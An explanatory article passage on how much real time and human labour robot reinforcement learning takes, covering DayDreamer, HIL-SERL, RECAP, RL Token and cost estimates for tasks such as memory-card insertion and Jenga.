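*DayDreamer* (2022) describes four physical robots that learned to walk, handle objects or navigate from scratch, without a simulator. A neural network compresses what the robot observes into a short list of numbers and learns how they change after each action. The policy then practises on sequences the network predicts. At ten samples a second, an hour on the robot provides 36,000 real samples. Starting ten predicted runs of 15 steps from each sample would give the policy 5.4 million steps to practise on. The researchers used the same settings on all four robots,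 which suggests that a new robot may need few extra trials for tuning.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats *DayDreamer* as an early real-world example of this approach. *Efficient model-based reinforcement learning for robot control via online optimization* (2026), published in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in July, presents a newer algorithm that learns directly on complex robots as it controls them, instead of following the usual practice of training extensively in simulation first.

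Tight-fitting parts are hard for learned models to handle. If a model misjudges a plug's position by 0.2 mm per step and the errors add up, it is off by 2 mm after ten steps, enough to miss the socket. This may be one reason the assembly results above came from methods that learn values from real attempts and do not predict how the parts move.

### Adding up the whole cost

The published practice times leave out much of the work. The memory card is a useful example because the Berkeley researchers report most of the quantities. This estimate assumes that each demonstration takes 10 seconds, each test attempt takes 5, and resetting the parts takes another 10:

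| Work | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Recording examples for the reward | 5 |
| 20 demonstrations, with resets | 7 |
| 32,000 practice samples at ten a second | 53 |
| Resets, pauses and computing during practice | 37 |
| 100 test attempts, with resets | 25 |
| Total | 127 |

The samples account for only 42% of the total time. An operator has to be present for nearly all of it to watch for mistakes, even when the arm needs few corrections. If a person can insert a card in five seconds, the arm must insert about 1,500 cards before it has saved as much labour as its training used. If installing the cameras, fixtures and software took another eight-hour day, that number would rise to about 7,300. Luo, Xu and colleagues suggest their method for factories that make many products in small numbers, where a batch could easily be smaller than that.

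Resets can take longer than the attempts. Each Jenga attempt lasted two seconds and produced 20 samples, so 10,000 samples required 500 attempts. Training took 75 minutes, or nine seconds per attempt. That left seven seconds for a person to restore the tower and label the result, and for computing and pauses.

The newer systems still depend on people in several ways:

| System | Demonstrations for each task | Who or what judges success | Other human work during practice |
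|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 20–30 | Usually a network trained on labelled examples | Corrections and some resets |
| RECAP | Yes, amount varies | People | Corrections on most tasks, and resets |
| *RL Token* | 1–10 hours | An operator | Optional corrections, and choosing when the small networks take over |
| *EXPO-FT* | A small set if the model needs it | A hand-written rule | Corrections and resets |

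In *RL Token*, the full method had overtaken its simplified versions at the cable task after five minutes of practice data. Collecting that data took about 40 minutes of experiment time, and the demonstrations for each task took one to ten hours, so the total was about 1 hour 40 minutes to 10 hours 40 minutes. For RECAP, the espresso task alone required 843 attempts, 429 of them with corrections. If each attempt took the 200 seconds allowed in testing, all 843 would take about 47 hours.

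*Large Reward Models* (2026) uses models trained on images and text to generate rewards, which could replace human labels. Resets are harder to automate because a robot that has dropped a part behind the table may be unable to retrieve it.

Pretraining uses the most data, but many tasks can share it. HIL-SERL used an image network pretrained on a public collection of photographs, which added no work for the researchers. People operated robots for tens of thousands of hours to produce the demonstrations for Physical Intelligence's model. If 20,000 hours of demonstrations support 1,000 tasks, that is 20 hours per task, compared with 2,000 hours per task if they support only ten.
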